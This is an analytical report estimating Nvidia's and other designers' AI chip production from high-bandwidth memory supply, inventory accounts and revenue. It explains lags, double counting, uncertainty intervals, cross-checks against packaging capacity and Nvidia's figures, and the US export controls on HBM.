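### Eight weeks from packaging to sale

Epoch AI's central figure for the lag between packaging and sale is eight weeks, which is also the bottom of its range of 8 to 16 weeks. The true lag is therefore more likely to be longer than shorter.

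A quarter has 13 weeks. If sales are even throughout, chips sold in the first eight weeks contain memory that entered packaging in the previous quarter, and chips sold in the last five contain memory from the same quarter. That would be a split of 62% to 38%. Epoch AI simplifies it to two-thirds and one-third. Roughly the same proportions work for an analyst who starts with memory:

**Memory in chips sold this quarter = ⅔ × memory entering packaging last quarter + ⅓ × memory entering packaging this quarter**

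HBM makers sold $9.5 billion of memory in the third quarter of 2025 and $11.2 billion in the fourth. If all HBM enters packaging as soon as it is sold, chips sold in the fourth quarter would contain $10.1 billion of memory, about 10% less than the makers sold that quarter. The correction is upward when HBM sales fall. Sales fell from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, so chips sold that quarter would contain about $7.2 billion of memory, or 10% more than the makers sold.

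Working backwards from chip sales to memory is harder for recent periods, because it requires sales figures from the following quarter. To estimate the memory Amazon used in late 2025, Epoch AI projected Trainium2 volumes for early 2026. It assumed that growth would continue at about 17% a quarter, which gave 390,000 chips, give or take 30%. Under that projection, the memory that entered packaging in 2025 was enough for 1.2 million chips, while Amazon's volume for the year was under 1.1 million. The difference is 120,000 chips, but it could be from about 40,000 to 200,000 depending on the projection.

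### What a longer lag does to a growing series

The faster production grows, the more a lag matters, because the memory being packaged today will go into a larger batch of chips than the one now on sale. The table shows how much an analyst who divides current memory use by memory per chip would overestimate current chip sales.

| Growth per quarter | 8-week lag | 16-week lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
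| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 20% | 12% | 25% |
| 40% | 23% | 51% |

HBM revenue grew by about 20% a quarter during 2025. If the true lag was 16 weeks, an analyst who corrected for only eight would still have overestimated chip sales by about 12%.

These errors concern when chips were sold. The chips will exist eventually, so the errors shrink as a share of the total when an analyst adds up several years.

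### Memory on Nvidia's balance sheet

The eight weeks begin when memory enters packaging. Before that it may have waited in storage, and afterwards the finished chip may wait for a buyer. Nvidia's accounts divide its inventory into three stages:

- Raw materials are parts that Nvidia has received but not yet used, including HBM.
- Work in process consists of unfinished chips. Some are only logic dies, while others already have memory attached.
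- Finished goods are complete products that Nvidia has not yet sold.

Memory in the first two stages belongs in ΔI, the term for memory not yet in a finished package. A finished chip in a warehouse counts towards N because the designer's suppliers have built it, even though it does not appear in sales figures.

On January 25, 2026, Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80% of this inventory relates to GPUs, that HBM makes up half of the GPU raw materials, and that 70% of the unfinished chips already have memory. It assumes the unfinished chips are 80% B300s and 20% B200s. It counts 700,000 H200s, worth about $2.45 billion at a production cost of $3,480 each, among the finished goods and treats the rest as 75% B300s and 25% B200s.

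Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, so the calculation also needs a production cost for each chip. At Wang's average price of $14.40 per GB, the memory in a B300 cost about $4,150. Memory made up about two-thirds of component costs at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which suggests a total component cost of roughly $6,200. A B200 has a third less memory and would cost about $4,800. Logic accounted for 13% of component costs in 2025, so a set of logic dies without memory might be worth $800.

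With a GPU share of 75%, the January inventory works out as follows.

| Stage | Value in accounts | GPU part | HBM | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $2.9 billion | 99 million GB | None yet |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $6.6 billion | 284 million GB | 1.06 million with memory, 450,000 without |
| Finished H200s | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 99 million GB | 700,000 |
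| Other finished goods | $6.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 214 million GB | 810,000 |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $16.7 billion | about 700 million GB | 1.5 million finished |

The total is roughly a quarter of all HBM that makers shipped in 2025. But ΔI is a change in stock, and much of this memory replaced older stock that Nvidia had already used. OpenCapital's *Raw materials* gives Nvidia's balance in April 2025 as $2.53 billion, so raw materials grew by only about $1.3 billion in the nine months to January. On the same assumptions, that growth is 33 million GB of HBM. Subtracting the full 99 million GB from nine months of purchases would make the chip count too low.

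### How the inventory changed by July 2026

Six months later, Nvidia held far more parts and fewer finished chips, as the quarterly filing from Nvidia (2026) shows.

| | January 25, 2026 | July 26, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion | +$7.5 billion |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion | −$1.9 billion |
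| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion | +$10.2 billion |

Nvidia's inventory of raw materials rose by $2.8 billion between January and April, and by another $4.7 billion between April and July. Raw materials and work in process made up 78% of its total inventory in July, up from 42% a year earlier, according to *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026). Hsiao attributes the build-up to Nvidia committing to scarce memory well before it started selling Vera Rubin in volume.

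If the January assumptions still applied, raw materials gained about 196 million GB of HBM and unfinished chips about 150 million GB. Rubin uses HBM4, which costs more, so the same dollars may represent less memory. At $20 per GB, the two increases would be about 141 million and 121 million GB. ΔI for the six months was therefore roughly 260 million to 350 million GB. An analyst who assumed that all of Nvidia's new memory had already gone into finished chips would overcount them by 0.9 million to 1.2 million, at 288 GB each.

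Sales figures would instead overstate production. Nvidia's inventory of finished goods fell by $1.9 billion over the six months, equal to about 250,000 Blackwell packages at the costs above. Nvidia probably sold about that many more packages than its suppliers completed, though write-downs could explain some of the fall.

Some of the July stock has since shipped. Shilov reports that revenue from Vera Rubin was $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. An estimate for all of 2026 should use year-end inventory, because using the July figure could mean counting memory as unused when it is already in customers' data centers.

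### Which assumptions are guesses

Nvidia publishes the three totals but does not divide them by product. The proportion of HBM in raw materials is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI uses a range of 30 to 70%, reasoning that Nvidia was more likely to buy HBM early than cheaper parts because HBM was expensive and scarce. Combined with the range for the GPU share, this gives 56 million to 148 million GB of HBM in January's raw materials. The uncertainty may be greater for July, because part of the increase may be ordinary memory for Nvidia's Vera processors.

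There is more reasoning behind the assumption that 70% of unfinished chips have HBM. Epoch AI estimates that a chip spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting before packaging, then about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and more testing. Those times imply that between 67% and 89% of unfinished chips have HBM, so 70% is near the bottom of the range. However, in an example in its FAQ, Epoch AI assumes that unfinished Blackwells have no HBM. Making the same assumption for January would remove 284 million GB from the table.

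The 70% should be applied to the number of unfinished chips, not their dollar value, because the reasoning behind it is about time. Chips with memory are worth much more than bare logic dies, so they would make up about 95% of the value of unfinished chips. Applying the 70% to dollars would give about 780,000 chips with memory, a quarter fewer than in the table.

The GPU share is based on Nvidia's revenue, 70 to 80% of which comes from GPUs. Inventory could have a different mix, particularly just before a new product goes on sale.

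Epoch AI acknowledges that it may also overstate HBM use in the last quarter of 2025, because it assigns to that quarter all the memory in chips that were unfinished when Nvidia's fiscal year ended on January 25. If that memory had entered packaging evenly over the preceding eight weeks, about 45% of it would have entered in January. That is nearly 130 million GB, worth $1.8 billion, compared with a total HBM market of $11.2 billion in the quarter. The finding that four designers used 97% of the world's HBM in that quarter could therefore be well over ten percentage points too high.

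Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells its finished and nearly finished chips within about a quarter. This is reasonable for products with long waiting lists, but export controls caused large exceptions.

### Chips built but not sold

In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia wrote down the value of its H20 inventory by $1.9 billion. Epoch AI divided the write-down by the estimated production cost of an H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Separate reports gave the same range, which is some evidence that the cost estimates are sound. At 96 GB each, the chips contained 58 million to 67 million GB of HBM.

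These chips don't appear in revenue, and the write-down removed their value from later inventory figures. Epoch AI adds them back in the months when it thinks Nvidia's suppliers made them. It estimates that 47% were complete by the end of February 2025, so nearly half of their memory had probably entered packaging before the end of 2024.

Nvidia later had another chance to sell H20s, but large orders never arrived. Sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Nvidia called them "insignificant" in its financial commentary, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy. Even if Nvidia had sold the chips at cost, $50 million would represent only about 17,000 of them.

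Other write-downs may include more chips. Nvidia recorded $1.6 billion of inventory provisions in the first half of fiscal 2027, but its filing does not break them down by product, so they could relate to GPUs, networking equipment or parts. Charges for excess purchase obligations, which came to $3.1 billion in the first half of fiscal 2026, cover goods that Nvidia has agreed to buy but does not yet own. Converting these charges into finished H20s would add chips that suppliers may never have built.

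Nvidia probably intended to sell the 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in its inventory to Chinese customers once it had permission. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers completed 15% of them in the first quarter of 2025, 22% in the second, 45% in the third and 18% in the fourth. Most would then have waited at least three months for a buyer. The timing is a judgement based on H200 production still being large in early 2025 and Blackwell taking over more of the memory and packaging as the year went on. It is unclear when the chips will reach China. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia assumes no data center computing revenue from China in its sales forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027.

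AMD had a similar problem with its MI308X. It wrote down $800 million of inventory in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of that in the fourth quarter, when it received export licences and sold some of the chips. The remaining $440 million was for chips that were still unsold.

### Unsold memory at the makers

Memory can also sit unsold at SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, which would inflate an estimate based on wafers but not one based on revenue.

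There is little sign of a large HBM stock in 2026. In May, Epoch AI described all three makers as effectively sold out. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and their lithography machines, which they would have little reason to do if the makers had plenty of suitable HBM in storage.

The evidence for 2025 is weaker, because Samsung could have made 12-layer HBM3E stacks before Nvidia approved them. Unsold stacks could explain part of the gap of about 0.5 billion GB between Wang's 2025 figure and the estimate from revenue. But an average price of $11.80 instead of $14.40 would close the gap without any unsold memory.

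The stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled in late 2024, by contrast, belong in the buyers' inventory because Samsung had already sold them.

### Forms of double counting

Most double counting makes the number of chips too high.

| What the analyst counts twice | Effect on the chip count | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| HBM in a maker's sales and again in a buyer's stock | Too high | Count the sale once and subtract any growth in the buyer's stock |
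| Unfinished chips, and the same chips when they are sold | Too high | Use later sales or the unfinished stock, but not both |
| Written-down chips that the designer later sells | Too high | Count them when built and leave them out of later sales |
| A chip under both Google and Broadcom | Too high | Assign every chip to the customer, or every chip to the design partner |
| Orders for the same memory with several makers | Too high, in forecasts | Use deliveries, or limit orders to what the makers can produce |
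| Each logic die as a separate accelerator | Twice too high for Blackwell | Count packages and use the memory per package |

Correcting twice for the same thing can make the count too low. An analyst might shift memory shipments eight weeks later to allow for packaging, then also subtract the growth in unfinished chips. Both corrections remove memory that is still on the packaging line. If shipments grow 20% a quarter, the second correction would make the result about a tenth too low.

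Adding separate estimates for Broadcom and Google would count the same chips twice, because Broadcom's AI chip revenue includes Google's TPUs. Broadcom expected $10.7 billion of this revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch AI subtracts 40% for networking, which leaves $6.42 billion for custom accelerators, and assumes that 85% of this, or $5.46 billion, comes from TPUs. From that, it estimates that Google received about 441,000 TPUs in the first calendar quarter. Adding the $5.46 billion to Broadcom's $6.42 billion would give $11.88 billion, which is 85% too high.

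Duplicate orders affect forecasts more than estimates of past production. A designer that needs 100 million GB might ask three memory makers for 60 million GB each, expecting none of them to deliver in full. The makers' order books would total 180 million GB, but the designer would cancel or postpone what it did not need. Nvidia's filing says that some of its supply agreements "may be cancelable, rescheduled, or adjustable" before it places firm orders. Part of its $279 billion of commitments in July could therefore shrink, although the filing does not show that Nvidia orders the same memory twice.

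Confusing dies with packages can cause a large error even when every other input is right. One million B300s contain two million large logic dies and 288 million GB of memory. Multiplying the number of dies by 288 GB, the amount per package, would double the memory estimate. Dividing the total memory by 144 GB, the amount per die, would give two million "chips", which is the number of dies, not accelerators.

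### AMD's unfinished chips

AMD's accounts need different treatment from Nvidia's because Epoch AI could estimate AMD's sales for the first quarter of 2026 when it built its model. Those sales include most of the chips that were unfinished in December 2025, so adding December's work in process would count those chips twice.

Counting the memory in AMD's unfinished accelerators twice would cause a large error. AMD had about $4.8 billion of work in process in December, and Epoch AI assumes that 40% of AMD's inventory belongs to Instinct, its line of AI accelerators, which implies $1.9 billion of unfinished accelerators. If about two-thirds of that value was memory, double counting would add over $1.2 billion of HBM, or about half of the $2.5 billion that AMD is estimated to have used in all of 2025.

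First-quarter sales exclude finished chips that AMD still held at the end of March 2026, so Epoch AI adds them. AMD's finished goods totaled $2.5 billion, which makes the Instinct part about $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that AMD completed 20% of these Instinct chips in the third quarter of 2025, 35% in the fourth and 45% in the first quarter of 2026. Two-thirds of the memory in the chips completed in 2026 entered packaging before the end of 2025, so about 85% of all the memory in the unsold chips belongs to 2025. When AMD sells the chips, an analyst has to subtract them from that later quarter's production.

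The 40% figure is a rough guess. Instinct brought in only 21% of AMD's revenue in 2025, but AMD attributed its growing inventory mainly to data center products, which also include ordinary server processors. Epoch AI uses a range of 15 to 70%, so the unsold accelerators could have cost from about $0.4 billion to $1.75 billion to make. Epoch AI has more reason to expect unsold chips at AMD than at Nvidia because demand for AMD's MI325X was weak, export controls disrupted MI308X sales, and AMD's AI revenue fell between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

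The MI308X needs a separate correction to avoid double counting. Epoch AI counts the whole $800 million batch in the months when AMD's suppliers probably built it, and leaves the MI308X sales of late 2025 out of its normal calculation. Including those sales would count $360 million of chips twice and make the MI308X total 45% too high, regardless of what each chip cost to make.

### Nvidia's H200s

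The H200s could be counted twice, because the $8.8 billion of finished goods on the balance sheet should already include the 700,000 chips Reuters reported. If an analyst added those chips and also converted the full $8.8 billion into Blackwells, the total would include more than 300,000 Blackwells that did not exist. Epoch AI avoids this by first subtracting the H200s' $2.45 billion from finished goods.

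The correction depends on Nvidia still valuing the H200s at full cost. If it had already written some of them down, the balance sheet would include less than $2.45 billion of H200s, and subtracting the full amount would undercount the Blackwells.

The same chips can also reappear in a later year. If Nvidia sells the 700,000 H200s in 2027, its 2027 revenue will include chips whose memory entered packaging mostly in 2025. An analyst who compares that revenue with 2027 HBM shipments would find an apparent shortfall of almost 99 million GB in the memory supply.

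### Memory lost in failed packages

An analyst who ignores packaging yield will overestimate chip production when working from memory shipments and underestimate memory use when working from chip production. If Nvidia had packaged all of the $24.3 billion of HBM attributed to it in 2025 at a yield of 95%, failed packages would have contained about $1.2 billion of memory, enough for around 290,000 B300s.

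Yields probably improved during that time. Blackwell's CoWoS-L packaging had lower yields at first, and a change to one of the manufacturing masks fixed the main problem by late 2024. Using one yield for several years would therefore overestimate early Blackwell production relative to later production.

The correction for packaging losses should apply only to memory in raw materials and unfinished chips, because finished goods have already passed packaging. At a yield of 95%, the 1.06 million unfinished Nvidia chips with memory in January would become about 1 million working accelerators, while the 1.5 million finished chips would need no reduction. Epoch AI's production costs include expected packaging losses, so an analyst who uses them to convert finished goods into a number of chips and then multiplies by the yield would subtract the same losses twice.

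## A full estimate for Nvidia and how to check it

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. An estimate based on memory puts the number built that year at 7.4 million. Unsold chips explain more than half of the difference, and the price of memory probably explains most of the rest.

### The mix of chips in 2025

The formula uses the average memory of the chips that Nvidia's suppliers built. Epoch AI's dataset lists Nvidia's sales by product, but its January 2026 version stops in late October 2025. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) gives Epoch AI's figure for the whole fourth quarter, 2,957,362 H100-equivalents. At October's average of 2.41 H100-equivalents per Nvidia chip sold, that is about 1.23 million chips. Adding the 3.28 million from the first three quarters gives 4.5 million.

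Suppliers also built chips that Nvidia did not sell that year, including the 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in stock and most of the H20s that Nvidia wrote down. Epoch AI assumes that suppliers completed 9% of those H20s in December 2024, which leaves about 590,000 for 2025. Nvidia also had roughly 810,000 finished Blackwells in stock in January 2026. The table counts only half of them because Nvidia presumably already had some finished chips in stock a year earlier.

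| | Sold in 2025 | Unsold | Memory per chip | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 0.78 million | 0.70 million | 139 GB | 206 million GB |
| H20 | 0.53 million | 0.59 million | 96 GB | 108 million GB |
| B200 | 1.66 million | 0.10 million | 192 GB | 338 million GB |
| B300 | 1.53 million | 0.30 million | 288 GB | 527 million GB |
| Total | 4.5 million | 1.7 million | 190 GB on average | 1,179 million GB |

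The average for sold chips alone is 204 GB. It falls to 190 GB when unsold chips are included, because so many of them are H20s and H200s.

### From $35 billion to 7.4 million chips

The calculation takes five steps:

1. The world HBM market was $35 billion, and Nvidia's share was 69%, so Nvidia's memory cost $24.2 billion.
2. At Wang's average price of $14.40 per GB, that is 1,677 million GB.
3. About 190 million GB went into stocks of unused memory and unfinished chips, which leaves 1,487 million GB.
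4. At a packaging yield of 95%, working packages contained 1,413 million GB.
5. At 190 GB each, that is 7.4 million accelerators.

The stock figure is the roughest. The earlier conversion from Nvidia's balance sheet gives about 380 million GB in raw materials and unfinished chips in January 2026. Growth over the year would be zero if Nvidia began with the same amount and 380 million GB if it began with none, so the calculation uses the midpoint, about 190 million GB.

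An earlier analysis by Epoch AI instead shifts the period for measuring the market back by eight weeks, to roughly November 2024 through November 2025, which reduces the market from $35 billion to $31.6 billion. This shift already accounts for memory on the packaging line, so only growth in raw materials has to be subtracted. Subtracting that growth, which was 33 million GB between April and January, also gives 7.4 million chips.

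### The gap

The 4.5 million chips sold and 1.7 million unsold make 6.2 million. The memory estimate is 1.2 million higher, a gap of 234 million GB. Changing one assumption at a time, the gap would close if:

- the price of memory was $16.90 per GB instead of $14.40;
- Nvidia's share was 59% instead of 69%;
- the world market was $29.9 billion instead of $35 billion;
- packaging yield was 79% instead of 95%; or
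- stocks grew by 436 million GB instead of 190 million.

The last three are hard to believe. Micron put the market at $35 billion and Goldman Sachs put it at $36 billion, the yield is far below any published estimate, and 436 million GB is more than Nvidia's entire stock of such memory. A 59% share is possible, since SK hynix's and Micron's sales suggested a range of 53 to 72% for the first half of the year.

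Price is the most likely explanation. In its work on chip sales, Epoch AI puts HBM at $10 to $20 per GB, so $16.90 is plausible. Wang's $14.40 is an average for all buyers, and Nvidia bought more of the newer, more expensive memory than most. Smaller changes to both price and share could also explain the gap, since a price of $16 and a share of 66% would reduce it to about 60,000 chips.

### Which input matters most

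In the table, one input varies at a time while the others stay at their central values. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Input | Central value | Range | Accelerators built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per GB | $14.40 | $12–18 | 9.1–5.8 million |
| Growth in stocks | 190 million GB | 0–380 million GB | 8.4–6.5 million |
| Nvidia's share | 69% | 60–72% | 6.3–7.8 million |
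| Memory per chip | 190 GB | 180–205 GB | 7.8–6.9 million |
| Packaging yield | 95% | 90–98% | 7.0–7.7 million |
| World market | $35 billion | $34–36 billion | 7.2–7.7 million |

Price alone changes the estimate by 3.4 million chips, nearly twice as much as stocks do. Learning what Nvidia paid for HBM3E in 2025 would therefore improve the estimate most, while a better figure for the world market would hardly help.

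Memory per chip is a smaller source of error here than in the comparison of H100s and B300s because Nvidia's mix of chips for 2025 is fairly well known. If the mix were unknown, the average could be anywhere from 96 to 288 GB, and memory per chip would be the largest source of error.

### How random sampling gives an interval

The estimate is 3.3 million chips if every input takes the value in its range that gives the fewest chips, and 11.8 million if every input takes the value that gives the most. This range is too wide to be useful. It is also misleading, because six separate guesses would rarely all be wrong in the same direction by the maximum amount.

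Random sampling, often called Monte Carlo simulation, accounts for this. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. When the results are sorted, the middle one is the median, and removing the lowest and highest 5% leaves a 90% interval.

The estimate also depends on how likely each value within a range is. Epoch AI's earlier analysis uses triangular distributions, in which the central value is the most likely and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at each end. With the six ranges above, this method gives a median of about 6.9 million chips and a 90% interval of roughly 5.6 million to 8.3 million. The median is below 7.4 million because the ranges are lopsided. Nvidia's share, for example, could be nine percentage points lower than the central value but only three points higher.

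Epoch AI's sales and stock estimates give 6.2 million chips, which is well inside this interval, so the two methods are compatible. This is a weak check, because the interval also includes 5.7 million and 8 million.

Epoch AI publishes both kinds of range for a different quantity, memory's share of AI chip component costs. It estimates that share at 63% for the last quarter of 2025. The range is 60 to 67% if only the cost of memory varies, and 54 to 73% if the cost of memory is at one extreme and the cost of every other component is at the opposite extreme.

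Sampling cannot correct a badly chosen range. If the price range were $10 to $20 per GB, the interval for Nvidia would widen to roughly 5 million to 9 million chips. The intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are similarly wide, with the upper bound usually about twice the lower, although many of them cover a single product in a single quarter.

Sampling each input separately also assumes that their errors are unrelated, which is partly false here. Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's share by multiplying the number of chips by the memory per chip and the price per gigabyte, so a higher price would also raise the share. In the calculation above, the analyst multiplies by the share and divides by the price, so the two errors would largely cancel. Sampling the share and price independently therefore makes the interval too wide, at least if the share comes from Epoch AI.

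### Why Epoch AI's memory figures cannot confirm its sales figures

That cancellation is a sign that the estimate is partly circular, which is a bigger problem. Epoch AI derives its figure of 4.5 million from Nvidia's reported revenue from AI computing, which was $111.0 billion for February to October 2025. It splits that revenue among products using comments from earnings calls, then divides each product's revenue by an estimated price, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300.

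Epoch AI then calculates Nvidia's 69% share of HBM from these sales. An analyst who works backward through every step from that share, using Epoch AI's own prices and stock adjustments, will therefore get Epoch AI's chip count again, even if that count is wrong by a million chips.

The calculation above did not give exactly the same number because it used Wang's price and a simpler estimate of stocks. The remaining gap of 1.2 million chips is therefore weak evidence of missing chips. It probably exists mainly because Epoch AI's model uses a higher memory price than Wang does.

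The comparison would be more informative if the estimate of Nvidia's share of HBM did not come from chip counts. SK hynix's sales to its largest customer provide such an estimate, but its range of 53 to 72% would allow anywhere from 5.5 million to 7.8 million chips, even if every other input were exact.

A check can also become circular when a modeller adjusts the model to fit it. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had made its Nvidia chip prices too high. With the corrected prices, the model's estimate of H100 and H200 sales exceeded the figure Nvidia had given, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly. This was reasonable, but the model's agreement with Nvidia's Hopper sales figure is no longer a fully independent test.

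### Epoch AI's projection for 2026

For 2026, Epoch AI instead estimates Nvidia's chip production from the memory supply. It takes SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers the industry starts for HBM, converts them into usable memory, and assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of it. Dividing that share by the memory per chip gives 5.9 million units, mainly B300s and Rubins.

Both of those chips have 288 GB, so it is possible to work out roughly how much memory the projection implies:

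- 5.9 million chips × 288 GB = 1,700 million GB in working packages
- 1,700 million GB ÷ 95% packaging yield = 1,790 million GB delivered to packaging
- 1,790 million GB ÷ 52% = 3,440 million GB worldwide

This is 16 to 43% more than the 2.4 billion to 2.96 billion GB estimated for 2025. In October 2025, TrendForce forecast that HBM consumption would grow faster, by 70%. With that growth and the same 52% share, Nvidia would get enough memory for 7.0 million to 8.6 million chips. Production time could explain part of the difference. If Epoch AI assumes the same five-month production time for Nvidia as for Huawei, some of the wafers behind its 2026 figure date from 2025, when output was lower.

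The 52% share is as important to check as the wafers. At 69%, the same memory would be enough for 7.8 million chips. The 69% is a share of money, whereas the 52% is a share of physical output, so the gap between them doesn't mean Epoch AI expects Nvidia's share to collapse. In 2025, Nvidia would have needed about 1,430 million GB to build 6.2 million chips and add to its stocks. That is 59% of the lower estimate of world output and 48% of the higher one, so 52% could mean a small fall or a small rise. Epoch AI assumes 44% for 2027 and 2028.

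Because the projection does not start from Nvidia's 2026 revenue, Nvidia's results can test it. The 2025 estimate does not have this advantage.

### Checking against packaging capacity

Nvidia's suppliers cannot build more chips than TSMC and others can package. Industry reports put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily, TSMC could process about 645,000 wafers in 2025. Epoch AI's component model assigns 377,000 of these to Nvidia and about 184,000 to Google, AMD and Amazon.

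If 6.2 million Nvidia chips need 377,000 wafers, 7.4 million need about 450,000. Adding the other three designers' wafers would bring the total to 98% of capacity, which is possible but leaves almost nothing for other customers. At 8.3 million Nvidia chips, the top of the sampled interval, the four companies would need 689,000 wafers. TSMC could have packaged that many only if the highest capacity reports were right and no other customer used CoWoS. Packaging capacity is therefore good evidence against the top of the interval.

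Packaging capacity gives little evidence about the low end of the estimate, since packaging lines can stand idle. The check is also not fully independent, because TSMC's capacity comes from industry reports but the number of wafers each designer used comes from Epoch AI's chip counts. JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2024 is close to Epoch AI's 187,000, but JP Morgan does not publish its method.

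### Checking against revenue

Nvidia's revenue provides a check on how many chips it sold. If it had sold 7.4 million in 2025, spread over the year in the same way as the 4.5 million, it would have sold about 5.2 million between February and October. Its $111.0 billion of computing revenue in those months would come to $21,000 per chip, which is less than the lowest price estimate for an H100 or H200 that year. Most of the chips were Blackwells, which cost far more. The revenue therefore rules out sales of 7.4 million, but Nvidia may still have produced that many, since unsold chips bring in no revenue.

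Epoch AI's projection of 5.9 million chips for 2026 may be too low, judging by Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, while the projection implies that its annual sales will rise by only 31%. In recent years, computing has made up 80 to 85% of data center revenue, with networking making up the rest. If that share still holds, Nvidia earned at least $86 billion from computing that quarter. Dividing this by a quarter of the projected 5.9 million chips gives about $58,000 per chip, well above the range for a B300.

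This could have innocent explanations. Rubin costs more than Blackwell, Nvidia may have raised its prices, and sales late in a year of rapid growth should exceed the quarterly average. Still, at $49,000 per chip, the quarter's sales alone would represent nearly 1.8 million chips.

### Checking against Nvidia's own numbers

Nvidia occasionally gives unit numbers, which would be the best check if it didn't switch between counting dies and counting packages. In October 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwells in four quarters, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025). Small print on his slide showed that he was counting dies, so the total was three million packages, at two dies each. SemiAnalysis had already noted that Nvidia planned to count GPUs this way from Rubin onwards. In 2026 Nvidia went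 back to counting packages in the names of its Rubin racks, so the meaning of a unit number depends on when Nvidia gave it.

Epoch AI's model estimates 2.54 million Blackwells up to that point, about 15% fewer than Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be too high, or that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper. Epoch AI did not adjust the Blackwell prices to match Nvidia's figure, so this is a better test of the model than the Hopper comparison, and the model did somewhat worse. The missing 460,000 chips would contain about 105 million GB of HBM. If Nvidia sold most of them in 2025, they would account for much of the 234 million GB gap.

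Huang also expected Nvidia to ship 20 million units of Blackwell and Rubin, worth $500 billion. According to Wccftech, Nvidia clarified that the amount covers all shipments in 2025 and 2026 and includes networking. That would be $25,000 per package if Nvidia shipped 20 million packages, which is too little for a Blackwell, and $50,000 if it shipped ten million, which is plausible with networking included. Epoch AI's figures of 3.2 million Blackwells sold in 2025 and 5.9 million chips for 2026 add up to 9.1 million, not far below ten million. But Huang's figure was a forecast and could have been too low.

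The product mix can be checked against Nvidia's statements about racks. Epoch AI converts its projected 5.9 million chips into 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 per chip. A B300 counts as about 2.5 and a Rubin as about 8.8, so the projection seems to include roughly 1.3 million Rubins, enough for 18,000 racks. In December 2026 Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. Even 2,000 a month for five months would be only 720,000 Rubins. Replacing the remaining Rubins with B300s would leave the number of chips and the memory unchanged but cut the total to about 19 million H100-equivalents.

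Analysts' forecasts are not checks of this kind. TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025) reports a JP Morgan forecast that Nvidia would also ship 5.7 million Rubin GPUs in 2026. Those GPUs would take 79,000 racks, many times the number Nvidia could have shipped by December.

### Why years are more reliable than quarters

Epoch AI also checks its estimates against the total supply of HBM. In about 5% of its random samples, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 100% of the world's HBM in 2025. Unless the companies used memory left over from earlier years, some of the inputs in those samples must be wrong. For example, the number of chips may be too high and the size of the HBM market too low.

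The 5% probability of exceeding the HBM supply suggests that the four companies probably did not use quite all the HBM in 2025. It does not mean that Epoch AI's estimate has a 95% chance of being correct, because a model that counted far too few chips would almost never exceed the supply and would pass this test more easily than an accurate one. For packaging, the probability of exceeding supply is about zero.

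Quarterly estimates are much more sensitive to timing than annual ones. If companies used $1 billion of memory in January 2026 but Epoch AI assigned it to the last quarter of 2025, the estimated share would be nine percentage points too high for the quarter but only three too high for the year.

The fourth quarter is particularly uncertain because of the January stock that Epoch AI assigns to it. Estimated use of 97% leaves $0.3 billion of HBM for everyone else, so a delay of a few days could remove the remainder or double it. The packaging estimate for the first quarter of 2025 is similarly sensitive, with use at 99% of capacity and many samples above 100%.

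## What US export controls on HBM changed in the evidence about China

Until the end of 2024, Chinese companies could buy HBM directly from its makers, so their purchases were included in the sales that analysts use to estimate world shipments. US export controls ended most of that trade. The controls also prompted a rush of buying just before exporters had to comply, and evidence from that rush is the best guide to how much foreign HBM China had stockpiled.

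### What the December 2024 rule covers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the controls through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau announced the rule on December 2, 2024, and it took effect that day, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until December 31.

The rule defines the restricted memory by its bandwidth density:

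**Bandwidth density = speed in GB per second ÷ area in square millimetres**

Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB per second per square millimetre needs a licence to be exported to China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. Epoch AI uses a standard footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres for an HBM stack, and a stack of that size exceeds the limit if its bandwidth is above 242 GB per second. HBM2E has almost twice that bandwidth, for a density of about 3.8, and HBM3 and HBM3E are faster still, so the rule covers all three. The bureau states that every HBM stack in production at the time was above the limit.

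The bureau chose density instead of speed so that designers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The definition also includes DRAM that does not follow the industry's HBM standard, so selling a similar product under another name does not exempt it.

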